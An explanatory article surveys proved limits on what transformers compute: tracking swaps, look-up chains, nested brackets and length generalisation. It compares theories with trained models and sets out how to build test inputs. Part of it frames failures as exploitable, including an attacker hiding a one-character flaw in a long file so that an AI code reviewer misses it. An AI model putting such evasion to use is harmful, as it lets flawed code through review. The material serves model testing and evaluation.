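Parity is a special case of tracking swaps. If each 1 becomes a swap of the first two places and each 0 a swap of the last two, A ends up in first place exactly when the number of 1s is even. Swaps must therefore be hard under any account in which parity is hard, which explains the entries for star-free languages, AC⁰ and C-RASP without any conjecture.

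Threshold circuits can compute parity, so TC⁰ needs a different argument, which David Barrington found in 1989. It uses two rearrangements of a set of objects, P and Q. We perform P, then Q, then undo P, then undo Q. If we leave out either rearrangement and its undoing, the remaining steps cancel and every object returns to its place. If we keep all four steps and have chosen P and Q well, the objects end up in different places. So if we include P and its undoing only when one bit is 1, and Q and its undoing only when another bit is 1, the final arrangement shows whether both bits are 1.

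With five objects, the combined rearrangement can serve as the P or Q of a larger sequence, so this trick works for logical formulas with any number of levels. Each level makes the sequence about four times as long, so ten levels take about a million rearrangements. With four objects or fewer, the rearrangements all cancel out after a few levels.

Tracking five objects is therefore as hard as evaluating any such formula. The problem is complete for NC¹, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with $\log n$. TC⁰ lies inside NC¹. If the two classes differ, as theorists expect, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can track five objects through sequences of every length.

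The obvious inputs to test are programs that keep reassigning the same few variables. A generator could write programs that give five variables different values, followed by any number of lines such as `a, b = b, a`. The question would be the final value of one variable, and running the code gives the correct answer. Failures could matter when a model reviews code, for example if the values are file paths and the last line deletes one of the files.

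The theorem doesn't give the number of lines this takes, which may be very large. The doubling shortcut for the four lines of code above also works for swaps. A network can combine swaps 1 and 2 while it combines 3 and 4, then combine the two results, so eight swaps take three rounds. To combine any two rearrangements, the network can store a table with $120 \times 120 = 14{,}400$ entries. If every round took two layers, a 32-layer model could handle 65,536 swaps. If a model of that size loses track after a hundred swaps, it has probably not learned the shortcut. That would be a failure of learnability, even though the test comes from a theorem about expressivity.

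### Which limits depend on a conjecture

TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ still appears to be unproved, although AI systems settled several famous problems in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but no separation of TC⁰ from NC¹. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this result concerns circuits that add and multiply, which could be much weaker than ordinary circuits. He adds that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

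The limits on hard attention are unconditional, because mathematicians proved in the 1980s that parity and majority lie outside AC⁰. Unconditional limits on soft attention with several layers took longer to prove. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) explain in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* that the best known results on threshold circuits rule out only those with slightly more than $n$ wires, while a circuit needs at least about $n^2$ wires to simulate a single attention layer. A strong enough limit on transformers in which every position sees the whole input would therefore imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

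In practice, a tester can mostly ignore the conjecture. If it were false, some threshold circuits of fixed depth could track swaps, but transformers with fixed precision cannot do everything that such circuits can. Training would still have to find the right weights.

### Following a chain of look-ups

In the string d b c b d a c b a, three look-ups lead from the final a to c. The previous a is followed by c, the c before that one is followed by b, and the b before that one is followed by c. Tracing a value through code with reassigned variables works in much the same way, because each step requires the most recent assignment to some name.

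For any fixed number of look-ups, the network can use the doubling shortcut, in which all positions find their next position at the same time, then each reads where that position leads, and so on. If the number of look-ups grows with the input, this task is also outside TC⁰, assuming the same conjecture as before. Each swap is a small look-up table from old places to new ones, so a network that could follow chains of any length could also track swaps.

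A single layer fails when a task needs two look-ups in sequence, and the proof doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers a prompt that lists the values of two functions, $f$ and $g$, and asks for $f(g(x))$. Suppose Faye knows $f$, Grace knows $g$ and Xavier knows $x$. Xavier can tell Faye what $x$ is, but Faye must reply before anyone has worked out $g(x)$, so she has to send enough information to recover any entry of $f$. A single attention layer has the same problem, because it forms its query from $x$ before $g(x)$ has been computed.

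This limit sets in at a realistic size. Each head delivers one average and one total weight to the last position. With 32 heads, 128 numbers per average and 16 bits per number, that makes

$$32 \times (128 + 1) \times 16 = 66{,}048 \text{ bits.}$$

A list that assigns one of $n$ values to each of $n$ items contains $n \log_2 n$ bits, which exceeds this capacity at about 5,300 items. The paper also proves that for random $f$, the error rate is at least a third of the share of the list that doesn't fit. At 10,000 items, about half the list doesn't fit, so the layer must be wrong at least 17% of the time. Few theorems about transformers give a tester both an input size and an error rate, but this one covers only a single layer.

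Chen, Peng and Wu extended the idea to any fixed number of layers in models where each position sees only earlier ones, as in nearly all current language models. They first had to block the doubling shortcut. Suppose a prompt contains, in this order:

1. the phone number of every manager in every year;
2. each employee's manager;
3. the name of one employee;
4. a year.

The model has to give the phone number that employee's manager had in that year. The entry "Ann's manager is Bo" comes after the phone list, so the model could look up Bo's number at that position in advance. But the entry comes before the year, so the position would have to store Bo's numbers for all years, and with enough years they won't fit in its vector.

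Three layers are enough for this prompt. The first looks up the manager at the position of the employee's name. The second copies the manager's name to the position of the year, and the third uses it to look up the number there. Two layers are not enough once the lists are long. In general, $L$ layers cannot handle $L$ long lists of this kind, but $L+1$ layers can, using vectors whose dimension grows only as a power of $\log n$.

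The proof treats each layer as a round of messages from earlier parts of the prompt to later ones, with a limit on the number of bits per message. Chen, Peng and Wu show, layer by layer, that many different versions of the earlier lists produce the same messages. After the last layer, at least two of the remaining versions of the first list differ in the entry the question asks for. The model gives the same answer for both, which is an invariance failure. The argument allows any computation within a position, so it also covers layer normalisation and all kinds of positional encoding.

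This is the strongest unconditional result of its kind, but the sizes are absurd. With $H$ heads, $d$ numbers per head and $p$ bits per number, the theorem guarantees a failure only if

$$n \;\geq\; (Hdp)^{2^{4L}}.$$

A model with vectors of 4,096 16-bit numbers has $Hdp = 65{,}536$. For two layers, the prompt must then have about $10^{1233}$ tokens. For 32 layers, the required number of tokens would have about $10^{39}$ digits.

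The theorem is more useful for designing a test than for predicting the size at which a model will fail. It suggests putting the lists in reverse order, so that the list needed last comes first, and leaving part of the query until the end. A tester could compare such prompts with the same lists in the natural order. If the model does much worse on the reversed prompts at equal length, the lack of a shortcut is a likely cause.

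### Matching brackets of two types

The string ([]) is correctly nested, while ([)] is not, although both have the same number of each bracket. The usual way to check nesting is to read the string from left to right and keep a stack of open brackets. Each closing bracket must match the one on top. Every step depends on the current stack, and the stack can grow as long as the input.

Hahn proved, without relying on any conjecture, that no hard-attention transformer can check nesting of unlimited depth, even with one type of bracket. For soft attention, Hahn's result limits only the model's confidence, as it does for parity.

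The impossibility disappears if the nesting depth has a limit. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives a hard-attention network with $D+1$ layers that checks brackets nested at most $D$ deep, for any number of bracket types. The network removes matching pairs from the inside out. In `[()[()]]`, the first layer cancels both pairs of round brackets, the second cancels the inner square pair, and the third cancels the outer one. The last layer checks that no errors or unmatched brackets remain.

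To find its partner, each bracket attends to the nearest one on either side that has not yet cancelled. On the left, for instance, the score for position $j$ is

$$\frac{j}{n} - m_j,$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if the bracket there has already found its partner and 0 otherwise. The first term favours nearby positions, and the second pushes every cancelled bracket below all the others.

Their second network uses soft attention and needs only two layers, whatever the maximum depth. The first layer computes the depth at each position by subtracting the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. The second uses that depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which determines what type of closing bracket may come next. The network attends only to earlier positions, as language models do. With some extra assumptions, such as giving every position the length of the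 input, it also works at unlimited depth. Like Chiang and Cholak's parity network, it avoids Hahn's limit through layer normalisation.

Yao and colleagues also proved that hard attention cannot check brackets nested even two deep unless its precision grows with $\log n$. With fewer bits, a fixed-length vector cannot encode a different label for every position. This limit is unconditional too, but it hardly affects large models, since a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can encode far more labels than any input has positions.

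Ordinary sentences would make poor tests because their clauses rarely nest more than three deep. Code and data formats such as JSON, which mixes curly and square brackets, can nest much deeper. A generator could open 50 brackets of random types, close them in the right order, then change the type of one closing bracket in half of the examples. The construction that removes one level of brackets per layer suggests testing depths greater than the number of layers. But the two-layer network shows that soft attention doesn't need a layer for each level, so no theorem gives a depth at which a real model must fail.

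Transformers may fail on long inputs before they fail on deeply nested ones. Yao and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of brackets with limited nesting depth, then tested them on longer strings. Accuracy stayed close to perfect when position was encoded as $i/n$. The models did not generalise well to longer strings when they used either of two standard encodings, one built from sine and cosine waves and one learned in training, even though the brackets were nested no deeper.

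## How well do the theories predict what trained models get wrong?

The accounts of what transformers can compute disagree about majority, look-ups and nested brackets, so they can't all be right about which tasks real models fail. In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues worked out what the six accounts and the sensitivity theory each imply for 19 tasks, then compared these predictions with the results of small transformers and large language models.

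C-RASP, the small programming language that moves information only by counting, gave the most accurate predictions of any theory in all three experiments. But the models failed most of the tasks, so predicting failure every time would also have been right more often than not. For language models, it would have been more accurate than every theory.

### Nineteen tasks and three experiments

The easiest task is to check whether a string is all 1s, and the hardest is to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. Majority, parity, bracket matching and chains of one to three look-ups are also on the list, along with some tasks that have not come up so far:

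- **Indexed look-up:** report the symbol at a given position in a list, or combine the bits at two or three given positions.
- **Hidden positions:** combine two or three bits whose positions are the same in every example but never stated.
- **Binary addition:** add two numbers of $n$ bits each.
- **Finding a link:** check whether a particular link appears in a list of a network's links.

For each theory, Altabaa and colleagues labelled a task easy if the theory's abstract model can do it at every size, and hard otherwise. They did this even when the formal result holds in only one direction. For example, they counted a task outside C-RASP as a predicted failure, although C-RASP is only a lower bound on what transformers can do. When nobody had settled whether an abstract model could do a task, they proved the answer themselves.

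They then ran three experiments:

| | Same sizes as in training | Longer than in training | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | one design with 4 layers | 27 designs: 3 sizes, 9 ways of handling position | GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Training on the task | 256 to 65,536 examples | 8,192 examples of sizes 8 to 32 | none, but three solved examples in the prompt |
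| Largest size tested | 256 | 256 | 128 |
| Easy if | any run passes at size 256 | any one trained model passes at every size | any one model passes at size 128 |

The language models answered without written reasoning because the theories concern a single forward pass. A model needed to score at least 90% to pass a task, on a scale where the best constant answer scores 0% and answering everything correctly scores 100%. On a yes-or-no task where both answers are equally common, this threshold is 95% accuracy. A model can therefore still get one input in twenty wrong on an "easy" task, which is enough for an attacker who knows which inputs those are.

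The rules for passing were generous in another way. In the second experiment, five runs of each of the 27 designs gave 135 trained models per task, and only one had to succeed. The results therefore show what the best model can do, and most of the others may have failed.

### A rule that always predicts failure

The table gives how many tasks each theory predicted correctly. The last row is for a rule that always predicts failure. The paper does not score this rule, so that row is a count of the tasks the paper's models failed.

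| | Same sizes (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Language models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always predict failure | 11 | 10 | 15 |

For small transformers, C-RASP clearly beats the rule of always predicting failure. The star-free account also clearly beats it at the trained sizes, but only ties with it on longer inputs. The sensitivity theory applies to fewer tasks, on which the rule would have scored 4 of 9, 2 of 6 and 6 of 7. Sensitivity therefore also does better than the rule for small transformers, but much worse for language models.

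A theory and the rule differ only on tasks that the theory predicts are easy. Relative to the rule, the theory gains a point for each of these tasks that models solve and loses one for each that they fail. C-RASP predicts that seven tasks are easy. Small transformers learned six of them at the trained sizes, so C-RASP scores five points above the rule. Language models were tested on five of the seven and solved one, so for them C-RASP scores three points below the rule. TC⁰ predicts that 15 of the language models' 17 tasks are easy, and the models solved two.

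Predictions of failure were much more reliable than predictions of success. Across all seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions were right for small transformers at the trained sizes, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. For language models, 38 of 40 "hard" predictions and 11 of 69 "easy" ones were right. But the language models failed 15 of the 17 tasks, so a tester looking for failures would do only slightly worse by picking tasks at random.

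The scores also depend on choices in the experiments. The language models had some success with majority and indexed look-up on short inputs, so a lower size limit might have turned some failures into passes and lowered the rule's score. The bracket tasks are a more serious problem because the models had to list every symbol that could legally come next at each point in the string. At the largest size, that means 257 lists without a mistake, and a model might fail at this for reasons unrelated to nesting. Without the four bracket tasks, C-RASP and the rule tie at 11 out of 13, and no theory scores higher.

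The 19 tasks also aren't all independent tests. Three are look-up chains of different lengths, two involve paths in a network, and four involve brackets. C-RASP's lead for small transformers is encouraging, but a different selection of tasks could easily have changed it by a few points.

### Right for the wrong reason

Some predictions are correct for the wrong reason, and parity is the clearest case. The star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP accounts all predict that transformers will fail at parity on long strings, but the small transformers already failed at 8 bits.

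There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, so each appeared about 256 times in the 65,536 training examples, and training went through the data eight times. The network had roughly 3 million weights, far more than it needs to store 256 answers. Yet Altabaa and colleagues report that its accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1% in the five runs. No limit on expressivity can explain this. They suspect that the sensitivity theory comes closest to the cause, since it concerns training. But that theory is about long strings, and some of Hahn and Rofin's transformers learned parity at 25 bits. At 8 bits, the training settings may have mattered as much as anything in the theory.

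Finding a link in a list is a similar case. It is hard according to both C-RASP and the star-free account, and small transformers failed at it when their only training feedback was whether the final answer was right. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and, during training, also told the model whether each link was the one in question. The same design then passed at every size except 128, where its best run scored 87%, so the network could do the task all along. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell how much each one helped.

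Binary addition also looks like a training problem. At larger sizes, accuracy kept rising with more data, which would not have happened if the network could not add. Accuracy also varied widely between runs that differed only in their training examples and random starting point.

### What the theories miss

Some wrong predictions have an obvious explanation. The theories based on hard attention predict that majority is hard, but small transformers with soft attention learned it and stayed accurate on strings eight times as long as any in training. TC⁰ and MPC allow more computation than a real transformer can do, so they predict that nearly everything is easy.

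Other failures fit none of the theories well. Small transformers learned a single look-up, but they learned two in a row only at size 8 and never learned three, although all three tasks should be easy according to every applicable theory except C-RASP. They also learned the parity of two or three bits at hidden positions, at least in some runs, but not when the question gave the positions. Both tasks should be easy according to the sensitivity theory. Combining a look-up with even a very simple calculation seems harder to learn than either alone.

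None of the five language models passed majority or indexed look-up at size 128, while a four-layer transformer trained on these tasks passed at size 256. A lack of layers can't explain the failures, since the language models have many more. Altabaa and colleagues point to differences in tokenisation, training data and training methods.

For indexed look-up, part of the explanation may be that differences in the input make the same task a different problem for the small model and the language model. The small model receives each position as a single special token, and the list always starts in the same place, so it only has to learn which token goes with which place. A language model reads a position such as "57" as ordinary text, and the list comes after a page of instructions and examples, so it has to work out where the list begins and count from there.

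Conversely, language models could find a link in a list, a task that small transformers failed to learn without extra help. Ordinary text gives a model a lot of practice at noticing that a phrase has appeared before, but little at deciding whether 128 digits contain more 1s than 0s. None of the seven theories takes this practice into account.

### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

C-RASP's good record on longer inputs is no accident, because researchers had already proposed it as a way to predict length generalisation, meaning whether a model stays correct on inputs longer than those in training. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a guarantee for an idealised learner. For each length $n$, the learner does the following:

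1. It sees the correct output for every input of length up to $n/2$.
2. It considers all transformers that get these inputs right.
3. It picks one with nearly the lowest complexity. This measure adds up the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights and a penalty for attention between positions that depends on position alone.

If the task has a suitable C-RASP program, then once $n$ reaches some length $N_0$, the chosen transformer is also correct on all inputs of length up to $n$. The program may use two kinds of information about position: a repeating pattern, such as odd and even places, and a fixed distance, such as "the symbol just before this one".

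The proof works by elimination. When such a program exists, the complexity of the chosen transformers stays below some limit, and only finitely many algorithms fall below it. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length. The learner discards that algorithm once the training inputs include that length, so eventually only correct algorithms are left.

The theorem does not cover the failures a tester cares about, because it guarantees success for tasks with a program but does not rule out success for tasks without one. It also gives no value for $N_0$, and real training uses only a sample of inputs and is not guaranteed to find the simplest transformer. Huang and colleagues did prove that some tasks, including copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers, have no suitable program. In a transformer of the permitted kind, the amount of information that the second half of an input can receive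 from the first half grows only with the logarithm of the length, but copying requires all the information in the first half.

The evidence that models fail on tasks without a program is experimental. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols in 17 simple formal languages and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. They had found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other 4 have none. The models generalised to the longer strings in those 13 languages and failed to in the other 4. The theory was therefore right for all 17 languages, whereas always predicting success would have been right for 13 and always predicting failure for 4.

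One of the failures is on a task where the input is a string of the letters a, b and e, and the question is whether the last letter other than e is a b. A program with one bit of memory can answer this by overwriting the bit whenever it reads an a or a b. Finding the latest value of a setting in a log, ignoring the lines that don't mention it, is the same kind of task.

In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 125 languages and strings of up to 500 symbols. They also found an efficient procedure that decides whether a language of this kind has a C-RASP program, so the prediction no longer depends on a person finding one. Models kept near-perfect accuracy far beyond the training length on languages with a program, but their accuracy on the others collapsed soon after it. Results differed sharply even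 between similar languages, such as strings made of the blocks ab and bbaa and strings made of the blocks ab and aabb.

These results describe only the best trained models. Yang and colleagues tried up to 1,000 random starting points per language, kept only runs with a perfect score at the training lengths, and plotted the best of them. A tester usually has just one model, which may well fail on languages that should be easy according to the theory.

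Results on a small set of tasks can fit more than one theory. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) proved exactly which languages transformers with fixed precision can recognise. Their models generalised perfectly on these languages and consistently failed on others. C-RASP includes all of these languages and more, and Yang and colleagues found that it predicted generalisation better on their larger set of tasks.

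### When a program exists but training still fails

The C-RASP prediction fails on a restricted version of parity. No C-RASP program computes parity for all strings, but one does for strings with at most 50 ones. It checks whether the number of ones is 0, 2, 4, and so on up to 50. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will generalise on this restricted task, but they don't.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains the discrepancy by program length. It proves that, for two restricted versions of C-RASP, the number of training examples needed grows at most exponentially with program length. The parity program has to list every case, so its length grows in proportion to the cap $k$ on the number of ones, and the bound on the number of examples grows exponentially with $k$. A program that checks whether a string has more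 than $k$ ones only has to store $k$, which takes about $\log k$ symbols. Its bound therefore grows only as a power of $k$, and transformers do generalise on this task.

This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that parity needs so many examples. But it does suggest that the length of the shortest program is more useful for a tester to know than whether a program exists. If the program has to list more cases as the problem grows, training is likely to miss some of them.

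For C-RASP as a whole, Zetzsche and colleagues cite earlier work showing that no general method can calculate how long the training strings must be. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (July 2026) describes itself as the first study of how much data transformers need to learn C-RASP programs.

### The effect of positional encoding

Two transformers of the same size, trained on the same data, can perform completely differently on longer inputs because of how they encode position. Altabaa and colleagues compared nine encoding methods and found none that worked for every task. A sine and cosine encoding generalised on indexed look-up when the relevant positions stayed among the first 20. Encodings based on the distance between tokens worked for a single look-up, where 5 of the 27 designs succeeded.

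Only one of the 135 trained models generalised on brackets of one type nested to any depth. It had no positional encoding, only a start marker, which fits the C-RASP program for this task because that program only counts brackets. Test results can also depend heavily on the model's design. Models with rotary encoding (RoPE) failed at 128 pairs of brackets even when they had trained on strings of that size, while the successful model trained on at most 32 pairs and still generalised to 256.

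Leaving out position information does not always help. Huang and colleagues trained models to check whether a string of identical letters has even length. A C-RASP program can do this only if it can tell odd positions from even ones, and their models with learned position vectors generalised on the task. They started each training example at a random position so that training also adjusted the later vectors, which would otherwise have been unusable on longer inputs.

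Theory can partly explain these differences when a head only has to choose a token by its position. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) proves the conditions under which a single head with a distance-based encoding generalises. The target token must be the same distance away almost everywhere in the input, and the encoding must be able to make attention peak at exactly that distance. "Copy the previous token" meets the first condition, but "copy the token in the middle" doesn't. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) compares encodings on a task of this kind. With rotary encoding, the learned rule carries over to longer inputs, although dilution gradually reduces its accuracy. With an absolute position encoding, the rule stays tied to the positions seen in training.

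The theory of length generalisation is weakest for rotary encoding, which most current language models use. The guarantee from Huang and colleagues covers only models with learned position vectors or no position encoding. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes that rotary encoding is harder to capture in such a theory and may make generalisation worse in practice. A prediction for a commercial model therefore assumes that results for other encodings also hold for rotary encoding.

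### Do the limits survive pretraining?

Small transformers start from random weights, while language models have already been trained on billions of words when they are tested. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied how this difference affects look-ups and copying in *Born a Transformer*. In their look-up tasks, the model is given a string followed by a query symbol, and must name the symbol just before or just after the query symbol's first or last occurrence in the string. In their copying tasks, it must reproduce a string forwards or backwards, and the string may or may not contain repeated symbols.

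According to C-RASP with positional information, repetition makes a difference but direction does not. C-RASP has programs for the tasks in which no symbol repeats and those that ask about the first occurrence, but not for finding the last occurrence or copying a string with repeated symbols.

Pretrained models did not follow this pattern on short inputs. Veitsman and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on strings of 10 to 50 symbols. The models copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly, although the theory predicts that this is hard. They did badly at finding the symbol that followed the first occurrence of a query symbol, which the theory predicts is easy. Looking to the right of the query symbol was always easier for them than looking to the left, and copying forwards was easier than copying backwards.

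The likely reason is that models get more practice at copying forwards, because they constantly have to predict what comes after a phrase they have seen before and almost never what came just before it. Veitsman and colleagues found attention heads for both directions, but the forward ones were stronger. Disabling either set of heads broke copying in that direction and hardly changed copying in the other.

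The bias also shows up in ordinary work. Llama 3 models received a list of software changes, newest first, and had to write the commands either to undo some of them, which keeps the order, or to apply them to another version, which reverses it. The models were nearly perfect at undoing changes and much less accurate at applying them. C-RASP does not predict this difference, so a tester who relied on it would have had no reason to compare the two tasks.

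After further training, the results matched the theory. Veitsman and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on each task with strings of up to 100 symbols, then tested it on strings of 101 to 200. It kept perfect accuracy on the six tasks that have a program and lost accuracy on the four that don't. The difference between left and right largely disappeared. The theory correctly predicted all ten outcomes, whereas always predicting failure would have been right for four. But these results come from one fairly small model, and only from runs that had fitted their training data completely.

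Larger models showed signs of the same limit when they copied longer text. The Llama and Qwen models made occasional errors when asked to reproduce about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin. Nearly all of these errors began just after a token that was followed by a different token elsewhere in the text, where an induction head could copy from the wrong occurrence. This evidence would be weaker if most tokens in the text had more than one possible successor, which is possible because filler Latin uses a small vocabulary.

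One result seems to contradict Altabaa and colleagues. In their single look-up task, the model must find what followed the last occurrence of the current symbol. The trained GPT-2 lost accuracy on this task and three others, yet some of their small transformers generalised on it to strings of 256 symbols.

The difference is probably in the test strings. Altabaa and colleagues used random strings of only four letters in which no letter appears twice in a row. In such a string, the previous occurrence of the last letter is four places back on average, and the chance that it is more than 20 places back is

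$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{19} \approx 0.05\%.$$

A model that looks only at the last 20 symbols would therefore pass at any length. Veitsman and colleagues placed every occurrence of the query symbol in the first half of the string, so the model had to look back at least 50 places, past many irrelevant symbols.

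## How can a theorem be turned into test inputs?

Most of the theorems name a function that transformers should get wrong on long enough inputs, but leave open which length and which prompt. A tester has to supply both, and can do so in six steps:

1. Choose a function with a proved limit, and note what the proof assumes about the network.
2. Find a real task that nobody can do without computing that function.
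3. Write a generator that produces pairs of inputs at growing sizes. The two inputs in a pair differ only in the token that decides the correct answer.
4. Add control inputs of the same length on which the model should succeed if the theorem explains its failures.
5. Before running the test, write down the size at which errors should begin.
6. Check the four conditions for an exploitable failure: inputs of any size, known answers, reliable errors and someone who gains.

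Scoring inputs in pairs also removes the need to correct for constant answers that are right by luck, as Altabaa and colleagues had to do when they scored single inputs. A model that always gives the same answer gets half of the single inputs right but never a whole pair, and a model that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right.

### One wrong symbol in a long file

Suppose a company has a language model review its code, and a contributor changes `if size < limit` to `if size <= limit`. The program now accepts one item too many, which in some programs lets an attacker overwrite memory. The model receives the whole file and has to determine whether it contains such a mistake.

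This task contains the function ANY, which is true if at least one item in a list is faulty. The relevant limit is continuity, the theorem of Pasten and colleagues that changing a small enough share of a prompt's tokens barely changes the output. All seven theories that Altabaa and colleagues compared classify ANY as easy, and small transformers solved it at 256 items, while at least one language model solved it at 128. One token in 256 was evidently too large a share for the theorem to apply to those small transformers, but one in 100,000 might be small enough.

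The theorem gives no usable threshold, but a single attention head suggests what to expect. If the head gives each of $k$ faulty tokens a score advantage of $s$ over the other $n-k$ tokens, the faulty ones together receive a weight of

$$\frac{k e^s}{k e^s + n - k} = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n/k - 1}.$$

A single fault keeps at least half the weight up to about 150 tokens if $s$ is 5, and up to about 22,000 if $s$ is 10. A tester can measure $s$ in an open model. With a closed model, the tester can still make a prediction, because the weight depends only on the ratio $n/k$ for a given $s$. If the model begins to miss single faults in files of 2,000 tokens, it should begin to miss groups of ten at about 20,000. This prediction goes beyond the theorem, since a real model has many heads and layers, but it is precise enough to test.

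At each length, the generator would produce four files:

| File | Correct answer | Expected result if dilution is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Original | no mistake | right at every length |
| `<` changed to `<=` once | mistake | missed more often as the file grows |
| Harmless change in the same place, such as a renamed variable | no mistake | right at every length |
| `<` changed to `<=` in one function out of ten | mistake | found at every length |

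The last two rows are controls. A model that misses even the mistake in every tenth function probably has trouble with long files in general, or does not recognise the mistake. If it flags the renamed variable, it is reacting to something other than the mistake. The tester should also put the mistake at different positions in the file, to separate the effect of position from that of file length.

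The example meets three of the four conditions before the experiment begins. The generator can lengthen the file by adding more functions from the same project, running both versions with `size` equal to `limit` confirms that they behave differently, and the contributor gains if the flaw gets through. The experiment only needs to test reliability. The correct answer is even easier to know for the single-token syntax errors that Pasten and colleagues used, but those errors are of little use to an attacker because a compiler would reject the file.

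### Moving a real flaw through a file

Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) ran the closest existing test in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*. They took five examples of each of three common web vulnerabilities and placed the flawed code, about 500 characters long, at different positions in files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters. They filled the rest of each file with other code, from the same project where possible. This gave 530 files per type of vulnerability. They ran each file five times on each of six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which were current in 2024, and asked the models to name the vulnerable line.

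They found fewer flaws in longer files, and fewer still when the flaw came late in the file. The effect of length is consistent with dilution. Continuity does not predict the effect of position, but Gemini 1.5 also did worse on late digits.

A tendency to flag code near the start of a file could explain both effects more simply. In the two larger file sizes, the models' wrong guesses clustered there. A model that always flags something near the start will find early flaws and miss late ones, whether or not any information has faded. Testing on files without the flaw would have revealed this tendency. Sovrano and colleagues had collected more than 750 patched files for another experiment but did not use patched files in this one.

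They also split files into chunks of 500 to 6,500 characters and had the models review each chunk separately. With the best chunk size for each model and type of flaw, the models found an average of 37% more flaws than they did in whole files. GPT-4o's detection rate for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, rose from 31% to 41%. False alarms increased too. Part of the gain may be luck, because a model that names a line in every chunk gets many more attempts.

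*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 64,000-token prompts that contained the relevant files and asked for a fix in a single attempt. The models edited the wrong files, invented changes and produced badly formatted patches. Dilution might contribute to these errors, but they are not the invariance failures that continuity predicts.

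Raju and colleagues also found that when agents fixed bugs successfully, they had usually accumulated fewer than 20,000 to 30,000 tokens of context. They attribute this to splitting the work into small steps. An attack that relies on dilution therefore depends on the reviewer reading the whole file at once.

### Proving that a model ignores part of its input

Tests like these cover only a sample of inputs. With access to a model's weights, researchers can sometimes prove that it fails on all inputs of a certain form. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) gives an algorithm that does this for one-layer transformers.

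The input consists of a fixed string, free text of limited length, and a fixed last token. The fixed string is called overwhelming if the model's next token is the same for every free text. For example, if the free text can be any string of 20 bits and the question is its parity, a single proof that the fixed string is overwhelming would establish errors on exactly half of about a million strings.

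The algorithm never tries all the free texts. It calculates how much influence they could have at most:

1. It bounds how layer normalisation can rescale the vectors, whatever the free text is.
2. It finds the lowest and highest attention score that the last token could give each position. For a free position, this covers every token in the vocabulary.
3. From these scores, it calculates the largest share of attention that the free text could attract.
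4. It works out how far this could move the attention output, then follows the change through the rest of the network. The result, $W$, is an upper limit on how far the output score of any possible next token can move.
5. It runs the model on one example and measures the gap between the two highest output scores. If $W$ is less than half the gap, the fixed string is overwhelming.

To see how step 3 works, suppose there are 30 free tokens with scores of at most 3, and the fixed tokens all score at least 2. With 150 fixed tokens, the free text can attract at most

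$$\frac{30e^3}{30e^3 + 150e^2} \approx 35\%$$

of the attention. With 500 fixed tokens, the limit falls to 14%. A longer fixed string therefore makes a proof more likely.

Step 5 uses half the gap because the highest score could fall while the second-highest rises. Suppose the two scores are 5 and 3, so the gap is 2, and $W$ is 0.8. For any free text, the first score is at least 4.2 and the second at most 3.8, so the model always picks the same token. If $W$ were 1.2, it would allow the first score to fall to 3.8 and the second to rise to 4.2. The algorithm would then return "Inconclusive", because $W$ is only an upper limit and the real scores might never move that far.

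Step 1 is needed because layer normalisation in the formulas of Stambler and colleagues uses the mean and spread over all the tokens in the input, so changing one free token rescales every vector. Standard layer normalisation uses the mean and spread of each vector's own entries, which would remove this source of uncertainty in a one-layer model.

Their experiments used a second algorithm for an easier case, in which the free text must be a reordering of given tokens. Reordering does not change the mean or spread, so the bound is tighter. They trained a one-layer model on news articles and used a passage from *Hamlet* and a sentence from Hemingway as free texts. The fixed strings were up to 500 tokens long and consisted of random tokens, news sentences or "what is it" repeated many times. Each input ended with a question mark.

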